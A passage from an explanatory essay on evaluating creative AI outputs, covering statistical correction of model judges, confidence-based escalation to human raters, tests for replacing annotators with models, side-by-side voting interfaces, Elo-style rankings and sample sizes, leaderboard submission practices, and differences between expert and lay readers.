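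A high agreement rate doesn't remove the need for human labels. A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time could still overrate one generator by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without other information, its average verdicts can reliably rank only generators that differ by more than 30 points. Dorner and colleagues found that the ranking of the top ten models changed greatly when Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, supplied the answer key.

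### Choosing which items people see

A judge's scores can also help a developer choose which items people label. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which the developer sorts all the items by the judge's score and divides them into ten groups. People label a random sample from each group, in proportion to its size, and the developer averages their labels, weighting each group by its share of the items. The final figure still comes only from human verdicts, but it is more precise than one from a simple random sample, which could by chance contain too many items that the judge rated highly.

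After this sorting, the best fixed correction described above reduced the average squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Both methods use the same information, so their benefits overlap. The main tests used labels for a quarter of the items. They covered chatbot preferences and whether sources supported an answer, but not creative writing. Still, sorting is so simple that it makes sense to try it first.

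It can also help to have people label more of the items that the judge predicts badly. Kim gives an example with two types of item, 500 of each, where the judge's ρ² is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. Reviewing 33 of the first type and 61 of the second gives as precise an estimate as 200 human reviews. By the same formula, reviewing both types equally would take about 101 reviews instead of 94. The saving is larger when the judge is good at one type and nearly useless at the other.

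Uneven sampling is risky because the developer has to know in advance where the judge is unreliable. Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes increased the error because the judge gave confident scores to items on which human verdicts varied. A small pilot study can reveal such items, but using the pilot both to choose the sample and to calculate the result can distort the estimated uncertainty. In one of their tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time.

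*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) proves that leaving out predictions, such as a judge's verdicts, that tend to point the wrong way can give a more precise estimate than using them all. This could matter for a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose verdicts usually matched those of annotators on English poems but differed on most English scripts. Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier human votes do not influence which items people see next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) removes that assumption for rankings of models.

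### Sending uncertain items to people

A corrected average shows which generator people prefer overall, but not which of two particular stories is better. To get a verdict on every pair, a developer can set a confidence threshold, accept the judge's choice on pairs that meet it, and send the rest to people, which is called escalation.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, set the threshold using items that people have already labelled:

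1. The developer chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people.
2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each labelled item.
3. Starting with a very high threshold, the developer counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the items above it, and calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate.
4. The developer lowers the threshold step by step, and stops before that upper limit exceeds 15%.

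If the judge disagrees with people on 10 of the 100 items above a threshold, the upper limit on its disagreement rate at 90% confidence is about 15%, which just meets the target. With 5 disagreements in 50 items, the limit is about 18%, so a developer with fewer labels has to use a stricter threshold. Jung and colleagues used about 500 labelled items in their main tests. The method guarantees that, in at least 90% of such calibrations, the judge will reach the target on new items of the same kind.

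The judge's confidence also has to match how often people agree with it. Both the confidence that models stated and the probability they assigned to their chosen answer were much higher than the actual rate of human agreement. The researchers therefore simulated a group of raters by prompting the model five times, each time with five examples of a different person's choices, and averaging the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 Turbo on one set of chatbot answers, this cut the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 percentage points to 10.

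To save money, a small model judged each item first, and a larger model took over when the small one was unsure. In 1,000 trials, each with a different random set of calibration items, the results were as follows:

| | Target agreement | Items the models settled | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, calibrated threshold | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Summaries, GPT-4's confidence taken at face value | 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
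| Chatbot answers, calibrated threshold | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot answers, GPT-4's confidence taken at face value | 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the chatbot answers when it had to judge them all. Escalation therefore made the accepted verdicts more accurate but left over a third of the items for people. At that rate, people would have to judge about 3,700 of 10,000 pairs of stories, far more than the developer's 200. The number would probably be higher because judges are less accurate on creative work, though newer judges might settle more of the pairs.

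In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2025) divide the work between people and models for a different purpose, to collect training data for a reward model. They trained a program to predict how well the reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels, then chose the mixture with the best predicted performance. The chosen mixtures produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. This approach sends items to people where human labels seem most useful for training, so it does not assume that a confident model is right. But it gives no guarantee about any individual label.

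### Why confidence can mislead when people are split

Where several people had labelled an item, Jung and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority. A guarantee of 90% agreement with the majority therefore doesn't mean that 90% of readers would agree with each verdict. If 60% of readers prefer the story in which the sisters reconcile, a judge's high confidence that the majority prefers it can be justified even though 40% of readers disagree.

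In the chatbot data, people also disagreed more about the items that the models left for them. On average, 82% of raters sided with the majority on those items, compared with 90% on the items the models settled. This is a good sign for the confidence measure, but it means that a single rater often can't settle an escalated item. If raters are split 60 to 40, one randomly chosen rater will give the minority's verdict 40% of the time, and the majority of five raters will still do so 32% of the time. For such items, recording the split may be more useful than continuing to ask for a winner.

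Dorner and colleagues warn that escalation can also bias a comparison between generators if the judge's tendency to abstain is related to how well the evaluated model performs. Suppose the new version of the generator writes more unresolved endings, and the judge is unsure about those. An average over only the pairs the judge settled would then leave out much of what changed. The developer should include the human verdicts on the escalated pairs, and have people label a random sample of the settled ones to correct any remaining bias.

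### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

A developer may also want to know whether a model could replace one of the human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to test this. At least three people label the same items, typically 50 to 100. The test sets each person aside in turn and checks, for every item, whether the model or that person agrees more with the others. A tie counts in favour of both.

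Suppose the model does at least as well as reader 1 on 80 of 100 pairs, and reader 1 does at least as well as the model on 85. The model is slightly worse but much cheaper, so the test allows it a margin. Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 when the model would replace experts and 0.1 when it would replace crowd workers, who cost less. A statistical test checks whether the model's score of 0.80 is reliably above 0.85 minus the margin. In this example, it is with a margin of 0.2 but not with 0.1. The model passes overall if it passes against at least half of the readers, after a correction for running several tests.

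The researchers applied the test to six models and ten datasets. With a simple prompt, every model passed on identifying the star ratings, from one to five, of restaurant reviews, but none passed on MT-Bench or on rating summaries. Two passed on the summaries after seeing four examples. On replies offering emotional support to young people, all the models passed for sensitivity, but all failed on four of the other nine qualities, many of which required more emotional understanding or knowledge of the context.

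Failing the test does not prove that a model is worse than a human rater. Models failed it on MT-Bench, even though GPT-4's agreement with people on that benchmark did much to make model judges popular. That dataset had only about 82 items per expert and two experts per item, so each comparison usually relied on one other person's opinion. Disagreement among raters makes the test harder to pass, because it is then difficult to tell whether the model or the human rater agrees more with the group.

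### Subjective datasets and low agreement

The original test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large studies. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if it is statistically clear that

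alpha with the model + 0.1 × (1 − human alpha) > human alpha

For a group with an alpha of 0.25, like the designers, the margin would be 0.075, so replacing one person could lower alpha to just above 0.175.

The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). When each model used whichever of up to five prompting methods worked best for it, they passed in 95 (47%). The 47% figure is probably somewhat too high, because each extra prompt gives a model another chance to pass by luck. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 datasets with at least one prompt.

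Results depended more on the task than on the model, and subjectivity alone does not determine whether a model can replace a person. No model passed on persuasiveness, where the human alpha was 0.31 and replacing one person with a model lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18. But on the chatbot comparisons that Miranda and colleagues collected, adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33.

Passing the test means little when human raters hardly agree with one another, because replacing one of them with almost anything makes little difference. Alpha was 0.12 for people's preferences between generated images and 0.01 for computer-generated voices. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. The designers' choices of phone screens would barely meet that threshold,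 and most of the landing-page ratings that Hopkins and colleagues collected would not.

Even a clear pass does not justify dropping all the human raters. Both tests measure whether a model judge can acceptably replace one person in a group, but not whether it favours one generator over another. A judge could pass and still overstate the new story generator's win rate by several points.

### Groups and individuals

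The tests also favour the majority view. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. Omar and colleagues show in simulations that a model can pass while following only the larger of two groups with different opinions.

The researchers propose running the test separately within each group. They tried this on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, using 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. This method needs several raters from each group for every item, and it works only if the developer knows which groups matter. For story endings, for example, people who want resolution may not differ in age or education from people who like ambiguity.

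Another version of the test needs no groups and rejects models that make the raters look much more unanimous, as well as those that reduce their agreement. In the main experiment, 49 of the 71 passes came from models that raised agreement. Raising agreement is desirable if the aim is to find a shared answer, but it would hide a real split between readers. The test also uses only one label per item from the model, so it can't check whether the model predicts that 60% of readers will prefer one ending. The researchers leave that to future work.

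For the bicycle repair shop's landing page, the relevant standard may be one person's taste. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that treats a single expert's choices as the standard and compares how well the model and other people match them. The shop owner could be the expert, and the other people could be designers who have read the same brief. If the designers know little about what the owner wants, the model could outperform them without being a good guide to the owner's taste. The developer should therefore also report how often the model and the designers each match the owner's choices.

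## Side-by-side comparison: the interface, the votes and the ranking

Developers use human verdicts to correct model judges, so any fault in how they collect those verdicts carries over into the corrected figures. For creative work, people usually compare two outputs side by side and choose one.

### Why people compare more reliably than they score

Suppose that one designer gives version A of the bicycle shop's page 3 out of 5, and another designer gives version B 4 out of 5. Version B may be better, or the second designer may be more generous. A simple model of a score is

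score = quality + judge's generosity + random error

When one designer compares both pages, that designer's generosity affects both equally and cancels out. If generosity has a variance of 1 across designers and random error has a variance of 0.25, the difference between two designers' scores has an error variance of 2 × (1 + 0.25) = 2.5. For a comparison by one designer, the error variance is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. One comparison would then be as precise as the average of five pairs of scores from different designers. Generosity would also cancel out if one designer scored the pages separately, but only if that designer's standard stayed the same, and people's criteria often change as they grade.

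In *UI-Bench*, Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) cite the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 theory of measurement, which is based on comparisons, as a reason to collect only comparisons. They invited 194 people with professional experience of interfaces to compare websites that ten AI tools had built from 30 briefs. They also cite studies of school assessment in which rankings based on comparisons had a reliability of 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Those figures are probably too high, because the choice of which pieces of work to pair depended on earlier results. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment showed with simulations in 2015 that choosing pairs this way inflates measured reliability.

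### Joint and separate evaluation

Comparison also changes which features matter. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered an average of $27 for the larger dictionary and $19 for the smaller one. People who saw only one offered an average of $20 for the larger and $24 for the smaller.

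Hsee argues that this happens because some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. When people see the dictionaries side by side, they can compare the number of entries, so they give it more weight.

The shop's customers will see only one landing page, and a reader will see only one version of the story about the sisters. A designer comparing the pages may notice that one lists twelve services and the other eight. A customer who sees only the second page has no reason to think eight is few, but will notice a confusing booking form. Similarly, a story with more description may look richer beside a plain one, although someone reading only the plain story would not have missed anything.

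Comparison can lead to better judgments than separate evaluation. Someone who needs a dictionary probably should care more about the entries than the cover, and people did so only when they compared dictionaries. But when a feature matters mainly because the other version is beside it, a developer can check the result by showing each version to different people and asking whether they would book a repair or read on.

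### Keeping the two sides equal

Voters should not know the source of each output. Jung and colleagues hid the tools' names and removed clues from web addresses. Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, lets visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its operator, now called Arena, also filters out votes when an answer reveals which model wrote it, according to the company's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

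Hiding model names does not remove every advantage of familiarity. In March 2026, Arena started turning 10% of its single-model chats into comparisons between two random models. Models did better than they should have when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies, perhaps because their answers fitted the conversation's style.

The same votes favoured the answer on the left. Suppose readers prefer the new version of a story 60% of the time, but one voter in ten always picks the left side. If the new version is always on the left, it gets 0.9 × 60% + 10% = 64% of the votes. If its side is random, it gets 0.9 × 60% + 5% = 59%. Random placement removes the advantage but slightly understates the real preference. When Arena calculates its rankings, it estimates the left side's advantage and corrects for it. Model judges can have a much stronger order bias.

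Both outputs also need to be presented the same way. Jung and colleagues required voters to view each whole page in full screen, so that a striking top section could not decide the vote alone. They gave every tool up to two attempts at each brief and up to two repairs if a page did not load. Figma Make, however, received summaries of the briefs, because it accepted only 500 characters of instructions and each brief ran to at least 150 words. It came second of the ten tools, and the results can't show whether the shorter briefs helped or hurt it.

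Voters also need live pages that they can scroll and click, on the kind of device that customers will use. UI-Bench covers only desktop layouts, but people looking for a puncture repair may well be using a phone.

### What to ask the voter

Jung and colleagues asked a single question, "Which project would you be more likely to deliver to a client?" They thought asking which page people liked more would invite answers based on personal taste. The wording seems sensible for professionals, though they did not test whether it changed anyone's vote. For the bicycle shop, a better question might be which page the voter would rather book from.

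An overall verdict lets each voter decide how to balance appearance against usefulness. But the most attractive page can win even if it ignores the brief, so the developer should check separately whether each page follows the brief, beforehand or with a second question. Asking the overall question first is safer, because an earlier question about originality could lead voters to give originality more weight in their verdict.

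UI-Bench offers no tie option. This works for ranking, since people without a preference should divide about evenly, but it hides how many people had no preference. If 30% of voters see no difference and the rest prefer the new version by 60 to 40, the new version gets 57% of the votes in a forced choice. It gets the same share if everyone has a preference and 57% prefer it. A tie button distinguishes these cases, and a separate "both are bad" button shows when voters find neither version acceptable.

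Asking how strongly people prefer one option can also separate narrow wins from clear ones, but people use such scales very differently, as the designers in Peng and colleagues' study did. A developer can still compare one person's strong and weak preferences, for instance to find the pairs that person cared most about. But adding up the strengths across people would give too much influence to those who choose "much better" most often.

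Written reasons are useful for improving the work, but asking for them before the choice can change the choice. In a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues, students chose a poster to take home. Those who first wrote down their reasons chose humorous posters more often, and a few weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the other students. Having to give reasons may lead people to favour whatever is easiest to put into words, such as a joke. It therefore seems best to ask for reasons after the choice, perhaps for only some of the pairs.

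The interface should hide other people's verdicts and the model judge's until the person has voted. Jung and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment on public voting in which a single early upvote raised a post's final score by about 25%. A model's verdict could have a similar effect, and people who see an AI's advice often move towards it. As with a list of suspected faults, the interface can show the model's reasons after the first vote and record any change as a second vote.

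### Three working designs

Anthropic, Google and Design Arena have each built a system for comparing outputs, and they give people and models very different roles.

Anthropic's *Skill Creator* helps people write and test skills, sets of instructions that Claude loads for a particular kind of work. For each test request, one copy of Claude uses the new skill and another uses either the old version or no skill. Where outputs have right answers, Claude also writes pass/fail checks. Anthropic says that "skills with subjective outputs (writing style, art) often don't need" test cases, and advises against forcing checks onto work that needs human judgement.

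A person then reviews the outputs in a viewer that shows one request at a time and has a box for free-text comments. From the second round on, the viewer also includes the previous version's output in a collapsed section. The formal grades are collapsed too, so people can form an opinion before seeing them, though they can also look first. Claude treats an empty comment box as approval and concentrates on specific complaints.

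This review is a good way to get comments that Claude can act on. It is weaker evidence that a new version is better, because the viewer labels the earlier output as the previous one, and a reviewer who has just asked for a change may expect an improvement.

Anthropic offers a blind comparison, but the judge is a model. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* says the comparison lets authors find out "whether a change actually helped". Anthropic's *Blind Comparator Agent* tells the judge to write criteria for the task, score both outputs and choose a winner, with few ties. It also tells the judge to focus on correctness and completeness and not to favour an output on style preferences. That is reasonable for a form or a data file, but style may be the main difference between two stories. The instructions do not mention a second run with the outputs swapped. For creative work, blinding the human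 reviewer would probably be more useful than blinding the model.

Google's LLM Comparator, which Minsuk Kahng and colleagues described in 2024, helps people study verdicts that a model judge has already given. A table shows each prompt, the two answers, the judge's score and a summary of its reasons. Charts beside the table show how often each model won on different kinds of prompt, and how often the judge gave a reason such as "more concise" in favor of each model. Clicking part of a chart shows the matching examples.

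A developer could use such a tool to find out that the judge picks the new story generator mainly for its longer descriptions, and then read those stories to see whether they are better. But the tool shows the judge's verdict alongside the answers, so it isn't suited to collecting independent human votes.

On Design Arena, people give all the verdicts. According to Design Arena's *Methodology*, a visitor asks for a design, and four randomly chosen models each make one. The visitor then votes on up to five pairs without knowing which model made which design:

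1. Design A against design B.
2. Design C against design D.
3. The winners of the first two votes against each other, to decide first place.
4. The losers against each other, to decide fourth place.
5. A tie-breaker, presumably between the two designs left in the middle.

Visitors know what they wanted because they write the requests themselves. In March 2026, Arena likewise limited voting on its video comparisons to the person who had written the prompt. The drawback is that every visitor sets a different task, whereas UI-Bench gave nearly all its tools identical briefs.

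Five votes from one visitor on one request also give less information than five votes from different people. The tie-breaker repeats an earlier comparison if the design that wins the fourth vote has already lost to the other middle design. The fixed order of votes leaves out at least one pair, so a visitor's votes could never show a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A.

### From votes to ratings

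A model that wins 70% of its comparisons may be good, or may have faced weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which many reward models use to score stories, can account for this. In the form that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each model has a strength, s:

P(X beats Y) = s_X / (s_X + s_Y)

Suppose that story generator X beats Y in 60 of 100 comparisons, Y beats Z in 60 of 100, and X never meets Z. All three start with a strength of 1. A program then repeatedly replaces each strength with

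new strength = wins / sum over opponents of (comparisons / (own strength + opponent's strength))

The first round gives X a strength of 60 / (100 / 2) = 1.2. Y gets 100 / (50 + 50) = 1, and Z gets 40 / 50 = 0.8. After many rounds, the strengths settle in the ratio 1.5 : 1 : 0.67. X should therefore beat Z in 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.67), or 69%, of comparisons, although nobody has compared them. Design Arena stops the calculation after 200 rounds, or sooner if the strengths have almost stopped changing.

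Most rankings convert strengths to the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. Design Arena uses the formula

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength)

If d is X's rating minus Y's, substituting this into the first formula gives

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating gap of 70 points means the higher-rated model wins 60% of the time, and a gap of 191 points means it wins 75% of the time. Adding 100 points to every rating would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps. A rating therefore cannot show whether the work is good, and one page will still come first even if every page in the comparison is mediocre.

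### Human designers and AI models

Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) uses such ratings to compare AI models with people. Contra Labs, which belongs to the freelance platform Contra, took 33 briefs from real clients, each with a human design. In 4,311 blind votes, 68 professional designers compared these designs and the models' versions. The ranking had 17 entrants in November 2026, including these:

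| Entrant | Rating | Share of comparisons won (95% interval) | Implied chance of beating the human design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestalt (an undisclosed system) | 1931 | 90% (86–92%) | 75% |
| Human designs | 1739 | 74% (71–78%) | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1713 | 73% (69–76%) | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1691 | 73% (69–76%) | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1668 | 70% (66–74%) | 40% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1663 | 71% (66–74%) | 39% |
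| GPT-6 Astra | 1638 | 66% (61–70%) | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1121 | 12% (9–15%) | 3% |

The last column comes from the Elo formula. The human designs are 26 points above Claude Fable 5.2, so they should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−26/400)), or 54%, of the comparisons between the two. Averaged over all 16 opponents, the formula predicts a 75% win rate for the human designs, close to the published 74%.

Gestalt, the highest-ranked AI system, is clearly ahead of the human designs, but outsiders can't tell what it is or how much human help went into it. The order of the next few entrants is much less certain. Entrants averaged about 500 comparisons each, which by a rough calculation gives each rating a margin of error of about ±40 points. The 26-point gap between the human designs and Claude Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance, but the 101-point gap between the human designs and GPT-6 Astra probably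 isn't.

Contra Labs also scored the designs against a rubric with 35 dimensions, and the scores correlated at 0.94 with designers' ratings of the models. The ratings range over 810 points, so a rubric that separated strong models from weak ones would correlate well with them even if it couldn't choose the better of two good pages. Contra's commercial interest in promoting professional designers is a reason for caution here too.

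### How many votes a comparison needs

To plan a comparison, a developer has to choose the smallest preference worth detecting, p. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real preference of that size, the number of votes is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

For a 55% win rate, this is 1.96 / 0.0025, or about 780. Small preferences need far more votes than large ones:

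| True win rate | Gap in Elo points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 195 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 75% | 191 | 29 |

Design Arena usually marks a model as preliminary until it has about 200 comparisons, and its main charts leave out models with fewer than 50. At 200 votes, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of 7 percentage points, or about 48 Elo points. At 50 votes, the margin is twice as large.

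A tie button can reduce the number of votes needed to detect a preference. If 30% of voters have no preference and the rest divide 60 to 40, a forced choice produces a 57% win rate, which takes about 400 votes to detect. With a tie button, only the decisive votes count, and detecting their 60% win rate takes 195 of them, or about 280 voters in total. This assumes that people press the button only when they have no preference.

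Separate evaluation needs more people than side-by-side comparison. Suppose 50% of the people who see version A of the landing page say they would book, and 55% of those who see version B say the same. Detecting that difference would take about 1,560 people for each version, or over 3,100 in total. A developer might therefore use side-by-side comparisons to narrow many versions down to two, then evaluate those two separately.

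The formula assumes that the votes are independent, which they are not if many people judge the same few pairs. The choices of Peng and colleagues' designers had an alpha of 0.25, so two votes on the same pair of screens correlated at about 0.25. If votes on web pages are similar, 26 votes on each of 30 pairs are worth

780 / (1 + 25 × 0.25) ≈ 108

independent votes as evidence about future briefs. Collecting one vote on each of 780 different pairs would be much better. The same problem limits what Contra Labs can learn from 33 briefs. If each entrant supplies one page per brief, even an unlimited number of votes would leave a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points on the win rate of one entrant against another. More votes could establish that designers prefer the human pages in this collection, but only more briefs could establish a lead of 54% to 46% in general.

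### What a single ranking hides

Two models can have the same rating even if no voter is indifferent between them. Suppose half the voters choose dark pages 90% of the time and the other half choose light ones 90% of the time. If one model makes only dark pages and the other makes only light ones, each would win 50% of the comparisons between them, and the ranking would show a tie. A shop owner choosing between them would need to know which style the shop's customers prefer.

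Separate rankings can reveal differences that an overall ranking averages out, but only if the votes are divided by the factor that causes them. In November 2025 Arena added a ranking for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts, and eight for occupational fields, including writing and literature. These rankings group votes by prompt, so they can show that a model is better at legal questions than at fiction, but not that its fiction appeals to only half of the readers.

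Removing unreliable voters can also hide minority tastes. Since September 2025, Arena has excluded people whose votes follow statistically unusual patterns, because it considers those votes arbitrary. This protects the ranking from random clicking, but depending on how the filter works, it could also exclude people who consistently like what most others dislike.

Preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose that three readers rank three endings as follows:

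| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | Reconciliation | Holding a box | Quarrel |
| Reader 2 | Holding a box | Quarrel | Reconciliation |
| Reader 3 | Quarrel | Reconciliation | Holding a box |

Two of the three readers prefer the reconciliation to the box, two prefer the box to the quarrel, and two prefer the quarrel to the reconciliation. Each reader is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, so it has no favourite. The Bradley–Terry model would give the endings equal strengths and predict a 50% win rate for each pair, although the actual votes split two to one each time. To look for cycles, a developer can compare the predicted win rate for each pair with the actual votes. In the example with the three story generators, the developer would have people compare X with Z instead of relying on the predicted 69%.

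Voters may also reward length and formatting. In 2024 Arena introduced a correction called style control, which estimates how much features such as length, headings and lists influence votes. In simplified form,

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B + c × difference in length)

where σ converts the total into a probability, r is each model's strength on a logarithmic scale, and c is the estimated effect of length. The ratings then describe how the models would compare if their answers were equally long.

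This correction is nearly the same as the one for the left-hand position, but it is harder to justify. An answer's position has nothing to do with its quality, but a longer answer may contain something people want, in which case the correction removes part of the model's real advantage. The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying the correction to answers based on web searches because style affected those votes differently.

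### Selective submission

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) object to how AI companies could use Chatbot Arena. They studied 2 million comparisons of 243 models and found that some companies tested many unreleased versions privately and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

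Publishing the best of several scores is a form of best-of-n sampling, so it exaggerates a model's quality. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

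Arena's operators replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not indicate different performance. They also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by up to 100 points, because the size of the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. (The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.) Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

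Both sides' figures are plausible given the number of votes. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11, so a 17-point difference between them is unremarkable. With the same standard error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average. With 3,000 votes for each copy, the standard error falls to about 6, and the best of 50 copies would gain about 14 points, close to Arena's estimate. Luck therefore adds much less than 100 points, but it can still move a model past several competitors.

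As Arena argues, new votes remove the part of a score that is due to luck, but they do not remove the advantage of choosing the version that Arena's voters like most from 27 that really differ. Arena considers this a benefit because its ranking helps companies find their best models. It is a benefit only if the site's voters want the same things as the people who will use the model.

Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 in Arena from the one it released publicly. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was an experimental version "customized" to "optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025, a software developer's blog). Arena then published over 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version.

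Companies can also train on the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the prompts and votes. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training examples from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model judge, so the result doesn't measure what human voters would prefer. The experiment still suggests that models can learn the style of a particular test, since the same training helped little on other tasks.

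Arena changed some of its rules after the criticism. In its *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions at once, the score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. In September 2025 it began marking every publicly released model that it had first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model had enough new votes. It also began publishing a list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had earlier found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, of which only 47 were officially retired.

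Other recommendations have had less effect. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to set a strict limit, such as three, on how many private versions a company could test at once. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several versions privately, receive the results and withdraw a model before its score is public. Arena promised in its 2025 policy to release all the votes behind the public ranking, but now promises only portions of the data.

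## What human judges add, and where they err

Rankings, corrected averages and escalation all use human judgments as the standard. People deserve that role partly because they judge well, although researchers can test this and sometimes find that it is false. The other reasons have nothing to do with skill.

### What a prediction leaves out

Suppose a model could predict with 95% accuracy which landing page the owner of the bicycle repair shop would choose. The owner's choice would still count for more, because the owner has the authority to set the shop's goals. If the owner decides next spring to attract people with expensive road bikes, a model trained on earlier choices will keep making predictions based on the owner's old preferences.

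The owner also knows the audience. If most customers are students who book on their phones between lectures, a page that impresses designers on a large monitor may be the wrong one, and nobody may have thought to mention the students in the brief. A person can also notice a fault that no criterion covers. People who used EvalGen kept finding new criteria as they graded, and a judge that applied only their first list would have missed the faults covered by the new ones.

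The owner of a repair shop decides what the shop is for but can be wrong about which page will bring in more repairs. A trial with customers gives better evidence about that. A story is usually meant for strangers, so its developer has to decide which readers' opinions count, and different groups can give opposite answers.

### Expert and lay readers

Untrained raters struggled to identify AI writing even before current models. In 2021, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found that untrained people could not tell GPT-3's writing from human writing, and that brief training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. That year, Marzena Karpinska and colleagues found that crowd workers, unlike English teachers, failed to distinguish AI stories from human ones when they rated the two kinds separately.

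Lay and expert readers can also disagree about which group of stories is better. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 models to write stories of about five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". These are the average ratings for creativity, from 1 to 5:

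| Judges | Human stories | AI stories |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| 96 lay raters | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Three model judges | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts were graduate psychology students with creative writing experience, not professional authors. They gave higher ratings to stories that differed in meaning from the others written with the same words. Lay raters and models gave higher ratings to stories that used a larger number of different words. But the analysis did not control for who wrote each story. The AI stories were longer and more alike, so any group that preferred them would appear to reward length.

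The amount each group read may explain part of the gap. The two experts read all 431 stories, while each lay rater read about 14. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in the AI stories. That repetition could annoy someone who has read 200 AI stories, but the phrase is unlikely to bother someone who sees it once. The experts also correctly guessed who wrote a story 94% of the time, so a dislike of AI writing could have lowered their ratings. Lay raters guessed correctly 81% of the time but still preferred the AI stories.

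In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) looked for types of reader in five earlier datasets, which covered 101 readers and 1,471 stories. They described each story with 17 measurements, such as sentence length and changes in emotion, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences. The readers fell into two groups: mostly lay readers, who cared more about readability and rich vocabulary, and mostly experts, who cared more about themes and how the story's emotions develop. However, no dataset had both lay readers and professional critics, so some of this difference may come from the stories they read.

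General readers and experts can't replace each other. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) recommends using both, with general readers judging accessibility and emotional effect and experts judging a text against literary tradition. Averaging their ratings could produce a score that reflects neither group's judgment. In the table above, the average of the expert and lay ratings is 3.0 for both human and AI stories, which hides a gap of more than a point in each direction.

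Most of these judgements concern very short texts. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers of fiction compared human and AI translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. They preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 judgements made during close reading (68%) and in 19 of 30 made after reading for pleasure (63%). Only the first result is statistically significant, but the percentages are similar, so the second may have had too few judgements. It is hard to collect enough for long works, because a reader has to get through 25 to 30 pages to give one overall verdict.

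### Imitations of well-known authors

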